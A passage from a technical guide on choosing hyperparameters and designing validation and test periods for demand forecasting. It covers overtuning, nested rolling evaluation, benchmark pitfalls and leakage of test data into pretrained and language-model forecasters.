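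Overlapping forecasts also reduce the effective sample size. If the average losses from neighbouring origins differ only because one day leaves the 28-day window and another enters, the 339 origins in 2024 provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

To choose between two settings, the analyst should apply the formula to the daily difference between their losses. The shared effect of the weather largely cancels in that difference, so the difference often has a much smaller standard error than either setting's score.

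### Fifty networks and one validation block

Racca and Magri (2021), in *Robust Optimization and Validation of Echo State Networks for learning chaotic dynamics*, show that a lower validation error can bring little improvement in forecasts of new data. They forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. The system is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. Its natural unit of time is the Lyapunov time, over which a small difference between paths grows by a factor of about 2.7.

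They used 50 echo state networks, each with 100 units and its own random weights. They fixed the ridge penalty and tuned two settings, how strongly the input drives the units and how strongly the units drive each other. Training data ran from 1 to 9 Lyapunov times, validation data from 9 to 12, and test data from 12 to 15. Before the test, they refitted each network's output coefficients on the training and validation data together.

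For each network they ran two searches of 49 settings, one using a 7-by-7 grid and the other using Bayesian optimisation. The Bayesian search started with a 5-by-5 grid, fitted a smooth curve to the errors found so far, and used it to pick 24 more settings. The table shows the median error over the 50 networks, in millionths.

| Search | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 23.0 | 60.5 |
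| Bayesian optimisation | 5.4 | 64.8 |

Bayesian optimisation cut the validation error by more than three quarters compared with grid search, but it did not reduce the test error. Its median test error was 64.8, compared with 60.5 for the grid, a difference too small to show that it chose worse settings. Its median test error was 12 times its median validation error, compared with 2.6 times for the grid. Some of the gap between validation and test error may arise because the test period was harder to predict.

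Racca and Magri then tried other ways of validating the networks, using two lengths of data and 100 test starting points spread over the system's range of behaviour. The next table gives the rank correlation between validation and test error, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the overlapping versions, each validation block starts one Lyapunov time after the previous block starts, rather than once that block has ended.

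| Validation scheme | 12 Lyapunov times of data | 24 Lyapunov times of data |
|---|---|---|
| One block after the training data | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Walk-forward blocks | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| K-fold, separate blocks | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| K-fold, overlapping blocks | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Recycle validation, separate blocks | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Recycle validation, overlapping blocks | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The rise from 0.31 to 0.85 reflects both better validation and twice as much data. Overlapping k-fold alone raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.65 with the smaller amount of data, and from 0.49 to 0.85 with the larger amount. These correlations are calculated across the winning settings of different networks, so they don't directly measure how well validation ranks the candidate settings for one network.

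Overlapping k-fold and overlapping recycle validation kept forecasts accurate for about half a Lyapunov time longer than validation on a single block did, roughly the same gain as doubling the data. With the longer data, Bayesian optimisation beat grid search on average in the test, but by less than in validation.

Recycle validation fits the output coefficients only once per setting, on all the data, and then validates on stretches of the same data. The validation error differs from the training error because the network predicts one step ahead from true values during fitting, but runs on its own predictions for several Lyapunov times during validation. A network that fits single steps well can therefore still do badly in validation.

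It wouldn't work for the running example, where no forecast becomes an input. Validation would repeat the fitting task, so the largest K and a lambda of zero would score best.

K-fold also succeeds in this experiment because the Lorenz system is stationary. Its path keeps returning to the same regions and its average behaviour doesn't change, so any past stretch is a fair sample of the future. Electricity demand with growth and new heating systems isn't stationary. Adding validation blocks from 2022 makes the scores less noisy but can't show how the settings would perform with the heat pumps of 2025.

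A single validation block did much better on a predictable signal. Racca and Magri repeated the experiment with an electrical oscillator that can behave either chaotically or as a combination of regular cycles. With regular cycles, the rank correlation was 0.80 for a single block and 0.97 for recycle validation. In the chaotic case, it was 0.49 for a single block, 0.66 for recycle validation, and 0.81 for recycle validation with overlapping blocks. Demand has regular yearly and weekly cycles but also depends on chaotic weather, so one validation year may be adequate for some settings and unreliable for others.

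### When more tuning raises the test error

Cawley and Talbot (2010) had already warned of this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier based on ridge regression on each one, adjusting the hyperparameters step by step using four-fold cross-validation. The average validation error fell throughout, but the average test error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

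The normal model above doesn't produce such a rise because it assumes that new candidates are on average as good as the old ones. Under that assumption, a longer search improves the expected choice, even though it also makes the winning score more misleading. In a step-by-step search, the early steps can find real improvements. Once the settings are near their best values, there is little left to gain, and further steps fit noise in the validation period and move the settings away from those values.

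Cawley and Talbot also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark data sets, one with a single scale for all the inputs and one with a separately tuned scale for each. The simpler version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never do worse. The flexible version had the lower validation criterion on 11 data sets, but a significantly lower test error on only one.

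On the heart-disease data, which have 13 inputs and 170 training cases, the flexible version lowered the validation criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. It had 14 hyperparameters to tune. The simpler version had two, like the grid over K and lambda. Adding a separate penalty for each group of inputs, a choice of lags and several ways of treating holidays makes the search more like the flexible version.

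Cawley and Talbot found that larger validation sets made the choice of settings more consistent. With 64 validation points, the chosen classifiers ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 points, the chosen settings were much closer to the best one, mostly within a broad region of low error. They conclude that when a score is used to choose settings, low variance matters at least as much as low bias.

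They also warn that reporting the winning score favours whichever method overfits the validation data most, which can change the ranking of methods. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found a smaller effect. They trained 36,000 models on two image-style tasks and three language tasks, with 30 settings per search. Choosing settings on the test data inflated the scores significantly, but only mildly compared with the variation between data splits. The ranking of models barely changed as long as every model was tuned the same way.

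The two findings are compatible because Fregonara and colleagues tried a modest number of random settings for a few hyperparameters, whereas Cawley and Talbot optimised up to dozens of hyperparameters on small data sets. Fregonara and colleagues also drew their validation and test data from the same pool, so we can infer little from their result about forecasting across a shift between years.

### How often tuning backfires

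Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in the published records of seven earlier studies. They divided it by the search's largest improvement in test performance over the first setting tried. A value of 0.1 means that the search had lost a tenth of that improvement by the end, and a value above 1 means that the final setting was worse than the first.

They found no overtuning in about 60% of searches and overtuning below 0.1 in about 70%. In about 10%, it was above 1, which means the analyst would have done better to keep the first setting. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, on a scale where most scores run from 0 to 1. Some of the excluded searches may also have done harm, because they include cases where the first setting was the best of all the leaders.

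Overtuning varied widely between studies. It was almost absent in one study of neural networks on four regression data sets. In two others, more than half of the searches had some overtuning, and more than 15% had overtuning values above 1.

In one of those two studies, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times cut the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single holdout. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 cut them by about 47%. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off. The odds were lowest for a penalised linear model, the class that includes ridge regression, and about five times as high for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees.

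The typical loss was small in absolute terms. For the penalised linear model with 500 observations and a single holdout, the fitted selection regret after trying 500 settings was about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Repeated cross-validation reduced it to about 0.35 points.

Overtuning was slightly more common with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but milder. One of the two versions of Bayesian optimisation tested had significantly lower regret than random search. Bayesian optimisation did better here than with a single block of the Lorenz system, perhaps because the validation and test data here were random samples from the same source.

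In some searches, each candidate got a new random split of the data. With a single holdout and one common measure of ranking quality, this made the winning scores even more misleading, but the chosen settings did better on the test data, since a lucky split could no longer favour the same region of settings throughout the search.

None of these data sets involved forecasting. A demand forecaster may be closer to the 500-observation case than the 5,000-observation one, because a year of overlapping 28-day forecasts contains few independent windows. Drift can also add regret that these experiments couldn't measure.

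### Fewer candidates or more validation data

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) says that overtuning has no commonly agreed solution. The simplest remedy is to try fewer settings, but the bias formula suggests that the shortfall shrinks proportionally less than the list of settings. Cutting the list from 100 to 10 lowers the shortfall from 2.51 to 1.54 standard errors, or by 39%. Tripling the amount of independent validation data would lower it by 42% and also make the choice of setting more reliable.

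Dropping candidates at random can discard good settings. If the true errors vary as much as the noise does, going from 100 settings to 10 reduces the bias in the winning score by 0.68 standard errors, but raises the winner's true error by the same amount. The analyst should therefore drop settings that are unlikely to be good, such as K = 50 with almost no penalty, and do so before seeing any validation errors. Dropping every second value of K removes little bias, because neighbouring settings are nearly identical.

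*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) supports keeping the search small. It chooses settings in a validation period, freezes them for the test period and re-estimates the coefficients at each forecast. It reports that accuracy usually differs little between the two periods if the range of hyperparameters is not too large and the data have no major structural change.

More forecast origins help only if they add new conditions. Adding a second validation year, which doubles the number of fits, therefore helps more than switching from weekly to daily origins within 2024. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) uses 12 validation origins, each followed by a 12-week block.

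### The one-standard-error rule

A third remedy is the one-standard-error rule, which favors simpler settings because the lead of the best-scoring one may be due to chance. The analyst calculates each setting's average error over k folds, and its standard error as the standard deviation of the fold errors divided by √k. The analyst then picks the simplest setting whose average is within one standard error of the lowest. Leo Breiman and colleagues first proposed the rule for choosing the size of decision trees. *Improving Forecasts for Heterogeneous Time Series by "Averaging"* (2023) applies it to rolling validation of food-demand forecasts.

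The evidence for using the one standard error rule in prediction is weak. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested it in simulations and on two real data sets. The estimated standard error could be 50% to 100% too high or too low, partly because the folds share training data, so their errors aren't independent. Compared with choosing the setting with the lowest error, the rule was often better at identifying which inputs belong in a model but often worse at prediction. On the real data, the lowest-error setting predicted better in 52% to 59% of random splits, a small advantage.

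*Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) studies a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. In its simulations, the rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest error. The rule's penalty matched the one an analyst would get by training on about 23% of the data. Liu and Dobriban report that the rule did not perform well in their simulation of ridge regression either.

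One flaw is that the rule ignores the correlation between candidates scored on the same data. Suppose the analyst validates two settings on three separate years:

| Setting | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 12.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Simpler | 13.0 | 21.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

The rule picks the simpler setting, because 17.0 is within 2.3 of 16.0. But the years differ mainly in their weather, which affects both settings alike. The simpler setting was worse by about 1 in every year. A better version of the rule uses the standard error of the difference between the two settings, and would keep the first setting.

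*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) uses a modified rule, which allows for this correlation, to decide how many resonances, or peaks, to include in a model of nuclear data. The original rule significantly underestimated the number of resonances, while the modified rule gave an excellent estimate. The study tuned the modified rule's threshold to get an approximately unbiased result, so other applications may need a different one.

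The simplest setting isn't always the safest for a growing demand series, because a strong penalty makes the forecast lag behind the growth unless the analyst removes the trend first.

### Averaging several good settings

Instead of choosing one setting from a group with nearly equal scores, the analyst can average their forecasts. For any day,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

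The averaged forecast's squared error therefore can't exceed the average squared error of the individual settings, although the best setting may still have a lower error. Averaging helps more when the forecasts disagree more. Five neighbouring settings on the grid give almost the same forecast, so averaging them gains almost nothing. Averaging the forecasts from two very different settings, such as a small K with a light penalty and a large K with a heavy one, may gain more.

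Averaging five ridge regression models takes little extra computation, because the average of five linear models is itself a linear model. Each of its coefficients is the average of the five models' coefficients, counted as zero where a model lacks that wave. With five neural networks, all five would have to run for every forecast.

Averaging also requires the analyst to choose how many settings to include and how to weight them, and weights tuned on the validation period can overfit it too. The public-health forecasting study optimises its weights using only data from before each validation block, to guard against leakage. Fixing the number of settings in advance and weighting them equally avoids the extra search. Cawley and Talbot list averaging among the possible remedies, along with stopping the search early and penalising extreme hyperparameter values. Schneider and colleagues found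 that stopping early reduced overtuning only slightly in their data.

### Nested rolling evaluation

The remaining remedy treats the search as part of the model and evaluates both together. An outer loop measures the error, and an inner loop chooses the setting again at each step:

1. Choose the start of an outer test block and set aside all data from that date on.
2. Within the earlier data, run a rolling-origin validation of every candidate.
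3. Pick the setting with the lowest average validation error.
4. Refit the model with that setting on all the earlier data.
5. Forecast the outer block and record the errors.
6. Move the start of the block forward and repeat from step 1.
7. Average the recorded errors over all the outer blocks.

Scaling, gap filling and any other choice based on the data also belong inside the loop. To build the final model, the analyst runs steps 2 to 4 once more on all the data.

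The final average estimates the error of the whole procedure, including any error added by choosing poor settings. It doesn't estimate the error of any single setting, because the inner loop may choose K = 3 for one block and K = 10 for the next. If the choice changes often, that suggests the validation data aren't enough to tell the candidates apart, or that the best setting is changing over time.

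In the running example, the first outer block could be 2024. The inner loop would fit every candidate on 2022 and validate it on 2023. For the second outer block, 2025, it would add a validation on 2024 with models fitted on 2022 and 2023. With 100 candidates, the two blocks need 302 fits if the analyst does each step from scratch. Storing and reusing repeated fits reduces the number to 201, about twice as many as a single search needs. The first block is the weak point because its setting depends on one training year and one validation year.

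Choosing hyperparameters again at every forecast origin would take far more computation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore choose them only at some origins. Between those origins, they keep the hyperparameters fixed and re-estimate the coefficients as new data arrive.

*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) shows that nested cross-validation fixes some problems but not others. The study used 11 collections of series and 10 types of neural network, each trained on many series at once. The inner loop tried 20 random settings per network, and the outer loop estimated each tuned network's error. In the main experiment, 30% of the series appeared only in the final test.

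With ordinary time-ordered splits, the nested estimate was below the true error in 32% of cases. If selection bias had dominated, it should have been below the true error in well over half. But the network with the lowest estimate was the best one only 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. Across all seven schemes, this rate ranged from 15% to 36%, based on 33 trials each.

The most accurate estimates didn't lead to the best choices, either. Time-ordered splits had the smallest estimation error, but their average regret was 0.034, on a scale where the seasonal naive error is about 1. The scheme with the lowest regret, 0.016, validated on series left out of training. When all the series were available for training, time-ordered splits had both the smallest estimation error and the lowest regret.

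Nesting may not be worth the extra computation if the analyst only wants to choose a method. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with a single round of cross-validation that both tunes and compares the methods. Over 12 algorithms and 115 data sets, the single round generally chose algorithms of similar quality, provided they had few hyperparameters. The ridge regression here has only two, K and lambda, although the study covered classification and not forecasting. A plain search is therefore probably enough to choose the demand model's setting, while nesting provides a second year, 2024, for measuring the error of the whole procedure.

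## Test periods in published benchmarks and for pretrained models

After researchers choose a model, they use the test period to measure its errors and check whether it beats the alternatives. The result can be misleading even if they split the data in the right place. Researchers as a group face a similar risk when they score their models on the same few test periods for years. Pretrained forecasters add another problem because their training data may include the test period.

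### Rules for the test period

Before scoring forecasts for 2025, the analyst should write down the final model, the forecasts it has to beat, the forecast origins and the error measure. Different measures can favour different models, so an analyst who chose the measure afterwards could choose the winner. Vasulkar and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same Delft building in which Prophet had a mean absolute error of 17.8 kilowatt-hours over 51 workdays, against 22.5 for XGBoost, but XGBoost had the lower mean squared error.

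If the test reveals a clear mistake, such as timestamps that are an hour off, the analyst should correct it and report the scores from before and after the correction. The analyst should not change lambda just because a score is disappointing.

A model should be compared with both the seasonal naive forecast and the best serious alternative. In the Delft test, TimesFM 3.0 with extra inputs had a mean absolute error about 43% lower than repeating last week's values. But when Vasulkar and colleagues compared it with XGBoost day by day over the 57 test days, they found no clear advantage. The 43% figure alone would therefore overstate the benefit of TimesFM to a building manager who could run XGBoost. The study also used the weather observed on the target day, which an operator would not have in advance. Using other weather sources, including archived forecasts, changed TimesFM's accuracy only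 slightly.

As in validation, the analyst should compare two models by the difference between their losses. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this in 1995. With d for the difference in loss at one origin, n for the number of daily origins and h for the horizon in days,

DM = average of d / √(V/n), where V = c_0 + 2(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_(h−1))

Here c_0 is the variance of d, and c_l is the covariance between differences l days apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts made h or more days apart share no target days. If the two models are equally accurate, DM falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

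For 28-day forecasts issued daily, estimating V requires 27 covariances, which is a lot to estimate from one year of data. A simpler check uses 13 forecasts from 2025 whose windows don't overlap. Suppose the ridge model's mean squared error is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's by 1.0 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.8 across the 13 windows. The standard error is then 0.5 and the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1, so the two could be equally accurate. If the analyst treated all 338 daily origins as independent, the standard error would be 0.1 and the ridge model would seem clearly better.

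Such an interval covers only chance variation under the conditions of 2025. It is also too favourable if the analyst tests ten models and reports the interval for the best one.

The HopFormer paper by Zhang and colleagues shows why the choice of baseline matters. HopFormer's scaled absolute error was 7.64% lower on average across six data sets and ten baselines. The most informative baseline is the same pretrained network adapted directly, without the regression stage that the paper adds, and it did better than HopFormer on four of the six data sets. HopFormer had the lower error on a fifth, but the paper reports that the evidence for this gain was not stable. The clear gain, a 71.2% lower error, came on synthetic electricity data where the models received the true future values of their inputs.

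### Which months the benchmarks test

Research on long-range forecasting relies on a small group of public data sets with fixed splits. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, describe the usual ones. The ETT data sets, which record the load and oil temperature of two electricity transformers in China, have 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. Most of the others use 70% of the record for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Applying these rules to the recording dates gives the following periods, with each ETT "month" lasting 30 days:

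| Data set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT, transformers | July 2016 to 25 June 2017 | 26 June to 23 October 2017 | 24 October 2017 to 20 February 2018 |
| Electricity, 321 customers | January 2012 to early February 2014 | February to late May 2014 | Late May to December 2014 |
| Traffic, 862 road sensors | January 2015 to late May 2016 | Late May to early August 2016 | August to December 2016 |
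| Weather, 21 measurements | January to mid-September 2020 | Mid-September to 19 October 2020 | 20 October to December 2020 |

None of these test periods covers a full year. ETT models are chosen on data from summer and early autumn, then tested on data from late autumn and winter. A similar mismatch favoured the wrong penalty in the earlier seasonal example. The ETT record continues to June 2018, but the standard split leaves the last four months unused. In the Weather data, the training period contains no November or December.

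The test periods are also short relative to the forecast horizons. The longest ETT forecasts reach 720 hours, or 30 days. The 120-day test period of the hourly data contains 2,161 such forecasts, but only four can fit without overlapping.

The seasonal mismatch may matter less than the dates suggest, because many of these models subtract the average of recent values before forecasting and add it back afterwards. *DBCM* (2026) describes the shifts in the standard test periods as often mild, so it also uses a harsher benchmark that adds artificial trends, cycles, sudden changes and noise to the test data only.

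Published tables usually give test errors without validation errors, so readers can't check whether the two rank the models the same way. Ait Yahia and colleagues report one case in which validation clearly failed. They fitted ridge regressions to daily exchange rates, using the previous 720 values to forecast up to 720 days ahead, and chose the penalty on the validation block. With six penalties to choose from, the test error was 0.916. When they extended the grid in both directions, the penalty selected on the validation block was stronger and the test error rose to 1.10. The wider grid still covered the original range, so the error rose only because the validation block led to a worse choice. Repeating the last value beat both, with an error of 0.810.

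On the seven data sets with regular cycles, their regressions had errors 21% to 68% lower than the seasonal naive forecast. The 68% figure probably overstates the regressions' advantage, because it comes from the Traffic data, where the naive forecast repeated the previous day and so predicted Saturday's traffic from Friday's. Repeating the previous week would be a fairer baseline for road traffic.

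### The missing last batch

Programs usually score test forecasts in batches to save time. The code behind Informer, an early neural network for long-range forecasting, dropped the last batch if it was incomplete, and many later projects copied that code. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the scores in *TFB*, a benchmark covering 25 multivariate data sets and 8,068 single series. They forecast one of the ETT series 336 hours ahead, which gives 2,545 test forecasts. The table shows the mean squared errors of two neural networks, PatchTST and FEDformer, and a linear model, DLinear.

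| Batch size | Forecasts dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer is more accurate than PatchTST when the program scores every forecast, but less accurate when the program drops 49 or more forecasts. A batch size of 512 makes PatchTST's error look 17% lower.

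The effect is so large because the dropped forecasts all come from the end of the test period. If only the scoring changed between rows, PatchTST's average error on the last 113 forecasts must have been about 1.4, more than three times its overall average. Those forecasts cover 2 to 20 February 2018, which includes the Lunar New Year, and the holiday may have made them hard.

Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the code of 16 forecasting projects in September 2026 and found that five still dropped the last batch by default, as did a sixth that predates the bug report. One of the five, xPatch, keeps the fault so that its scores are comparable with older published ones, and reports corrected results separately. A reader comparing two papers therefore has to check the code as well as the tables.

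### Unequal tuning

Some comparisons give every model the same settings, which can favour some models over others. The most important setting is often the look-back window, the number of past values a model receives. A 96-hour window is too short to cover a weekly cycle, which takes 168 hours. In results compiled by Ait Yahia and colleagues, lengthening the window from 96 to 720 hours lowered the error of CycleNet, a linear model that also learns a repeating cycle, from 0.486 to 0.406 on the Traffic data. That reduction is larger than the gap between most competing models. On one ETT data set, however, 336 hours worked better than 720.

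Abdelmalak, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, found that failing to tune the window for each task can reverse the ranking of models. For example, DLinear's creators warned that windows shorter than 336 lead to underfitting, but for years many later papers ran it with a window of 96 and reported an error of about 0.196 on the Weather data. Tuning the window lowers the error to between 0.168 and 0.176.

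Benchmarks may also tune models on the test period. Qiu and colleagues tried up to eight settings per method and kept the best result, and BasicTS+, another benchmark, reports each model's best result over four window lengths. If "best" means the lowest test error, the test period has served as a validation period, and the reported errors are biased downward.

The same bias can build up across papers even if nobody tunes on the test data. When dozens of teams publish only the designs that beat earlier ones on the same 120 days of ETT data, some of the published designs are there because they happened to suit that winter. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that the field has become a competition for small numerical gains on fixed data sets and horizons.

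### Whether long-range forecasting has a best model

Papers that introduce a new model usually report that it outperforms existing models. PatchTST had the lowest mean squared error in 87.5% of the comparisons in its paper, and TimeXer, published a year later, in 85.7% of those in its own. The iTransformer paper reported wins in only a third of comparisons when it counted each data set separately, but in 71.4% after averaging the four similar ETT data sets into one.

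Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether these wins hold when the models are tuned and trained in the same way. They gave five leading models the same search budget of 40 trials on each of 14 data sets, chose settings by validation error, and trained each final model three times. In total, they trained more than 3,500 networks.

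No model won consistently. iTransformer had the lowest average error, 0.57 against 0.71 to 0.80 for three of its rivals, but almost all of its lead came from one set of brain recordings. Without that data set, those four models had average errors between 0.48 and 0.51. The fifth model, TimeMixer, failed to converge on the exchange rates, which distorted its average. Another check used six data sets and left out one of the four forecast horizons at a time. TimeXer won without the 96-step or the 192-step horizon, DLinear without the 336-step horizon, and iTransformer without the 720-step horizon.

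They then built their own model, iPatch, which had the best average rank of the six. A Friedman test, which checks whether models' ranks differ by more than chance, gave a p-value of 0.95. So a paper could have presented iPatch as the new leader when its lead could easily be due to chance. The test can't prove that the models are equally good, since 14 data sets are too few to detect small differences, and some of the ETT sets record the same transformer at different intervals.

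The same caution applies to their one positive claim, that iPatch is significantly better than iTransformer, which they base on its wins on 11 of the 14 data sets. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, and six models form 15 pairs, so one such result isn't surprising.

Brigato and colleagues anticipate the objections that their tuning may have been imperfect, that they left out older models, and that some models may really be best on particular data. They reply that they aimed to show how easily the rankings change. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reached the same conclusion.

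Others still see real differences between models. Abdelmalak and colleagues conclude that models which treat each series separately, such as PatchTST, perform best once the look-back window is tuned. Qiu and colleagues found that linear methods do well on data with trends or large shifts, while transformers, a type of neural network, do well on strongly seasonal data. Brigato and colleagues compared PatchTST, a transformer, with DLinear on one data set with a clear pattern and one without, and PatchTST did better on both. They acknowledge that two data sets are too few to settle the matter.

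Researchers agree more on including simple models in the comparison. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression beats many neural networks, including iTransformer and the pretrained model Chronos Base. But linear regression can also fail badly. In the single-series experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it was the most accurate method on 929 series, more than any of its 20 rivals, yet its average scaled error was in the billions, presumably because some forecasts diverged. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* adds that comparisons often overlook design differences that look like implementation details, so even when a model really is more accurate, the comparison may not show which part of it is responsible.

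For the demand forecaster, the published rankings are useful for drawing up a shortlist. The leading models differ so little that performance on the region's own validation years is a better guide for choosing among them.

### When a pretrained model has already seen the test

Time-series foundation models such as TimesFM are pretrained forecasters. Their developers chose the training data, so it may include an analyst's test period even if the analyst splits the data carefully.

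Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 time-series foundation models published up to January 2026. Of the 401 data sets they identified, only 6% had not been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a data set of Australian electricity demand, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it as a source of supposedly unseen series, so comparing all four models on that data set would be unfair.

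Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because people rename and transform the data. The Electricity data set goes by at least three names, and one collection contains part of the Australian demand data divided by 1,000. Solar power records from Alabama appear in several collections at different time intervals. The TiRex and Toto teams left these records out of their models' training data as a precaution, and the TiRex team noted how hard it is to check whether the copies match. In some documented cases, overlap improved test scores by more than 50%.

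Even a data set that no developer has used can be compromised, because related series move together. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 has information about that crash, which gives it an unfair advantage in forecasting American share prices for the same weeks. The running example cuts neighbouring regions' data on a common date for this reason, but an analyst cannot do that to the training data of somebody else's model. The effect is hard to measure because that would mean retraining the model without the related series.

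The Delft study's test period ended in March 2024, more than two years before Google released TimesFM 3.0 in August 2026. The building's records came from the university, so they probably weren't in the model's training data. That data could have included other Dutch electricity series from the same winter, however, whereas XGBoost used only the building's past. If it did, the small gap between the two models would make TimesFM look better than it is.

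Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid overlap between training and test data. GIFT-Eval supplies a training collection of about 230 billion values, separate from its test data, which helps only if developers train on that collection. *It's TIME* (2026) uses new data sets, and TempusBench has 48 tasks from sources absent from every known training collection. Both make test series less likely to appear in the training data, but a new data set about an old period can still contain series related to those used in training. TempusBench also proposes live evaluation, where models forecast values that don't exist yet, and Fidel-TS draws its data from restricted live feeds. The M6 forecasting competition had already scored entrants on future prices of financial assets.

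The choice of test data can also mislead. Meyer and colleagues cite a finding that hand-picking four test sets could make 46% of the models in a benchmark look like the best.

### Language models that forecast events

The same problem arises when language models estimate the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election. To test a model on past events, researchers need questions whose answers weren't in its training text. The obvious rule is to use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which that text supposedly ends.

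*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers don't publish training cutoffs for setting test periods, and that the published dates can be wrong. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and responded that it had no information about later events, but the true cutoff can be a few months after the stated one. Starting the test period after the model's release date is safer, unless the developer later adds news to the system prompt. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff also varies by topic.

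*WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for a given model if the question opened before that model's cutoff. Without access to outside evidence, the models did worse on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. This drop is consistent with the models remembering earlier outcomes, although part of it may come from later questions being harder.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the leakage problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured leakage with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). It found that models' forecasts could still benefit from later facts even when their reasoning didn't mention them. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) instead counts the later facts that appear in a model's answer. That measure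 is useful for a historical essay, but it can miss leakage in a forecast, because a probability of 95% can reflect a remembered outcome without stating it.

Web search can also leak answers to the model. A search limited to pages published before an election can return a page that was updated afterwards and has the winner's name in a sidebar. Some benchmarks therefore save copies of web pages in advance and let the model search only those. Others scan the search results for leaked answers. ForecastBench and FutureX avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

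A more thorough approach is to train the model only on text from before the test period, as *Time Machine GPT* (2024) does. A language model trained on later text may link "Enron" with "bankrupt", which would spoil a test on share prices from before the company's collapse. The drawback is that the test measures the specially trained model, while the analyst may want to use a newer and stronger one.

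### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Checking test data against training lists | Known copies | Disguised copies, related series, unlisted data |
| Fresh data sets about past periods | Most direct copies | Related series from the same dates |
| Test dates after the model's release | Copies and related series | Choices the analyst makes after seeing the outcomes |
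| Live forecasts, recorded in advance | The analyst's hindsight as well | Untested seasons and rare events |

Testing only on dates after the release is the most practical of these options for a demand forecaster, but it requires a long wait. By early December 2026, only three or four non-overlapping 28-day windows had passed since the release of TimesFM 3.0, and they didn't include a full winter. A full year of results would arrive in August 2027, and by then Google may have replaced the model, as it replaced version 2.5 within about a year.

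An analyst who can't wait can report the comparison on 2025 while stating that the pretrained model may have had an advantage. If the ridge model is more accurate anyway, the result is convincing. If the pretrained model is only slightly more accurate, the analyst should run both side by side for a few months before switching.

### Choosing settings when the weights are fixed

A pretrained model with fixed weights needs no training period, but an analyst still has to choose its settings. Vasulkar and colleagues used their validation period to choose how much history TimesFM receives and how it produces its forecasts. An analyst may also have to decide which version of the model to use, which outside inputs to include, and whether to average its forecast with another one.

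In the running example, this frees 2022 and 2023 for validation along with 2024, apart from the first weeks, which the model needs as history. The settings can then be validated on three winters without refitting.

The pretrained model may also have been trained on data from 2022 to 2024, but this matters less for choosing the history length than for comparing the model with ridge regression. If leakage lowers the error by the same amount for every history length, the best length stays the same. The reduction may differ between lengths, since a longer history could make it easier for the model to match a series to one in its training data. It is therefore reasonable to choose the history length on 2022 to 2024 and save the data from after the model's release for the comparison with ridge regression, where leakage would favour only the pretrained model.
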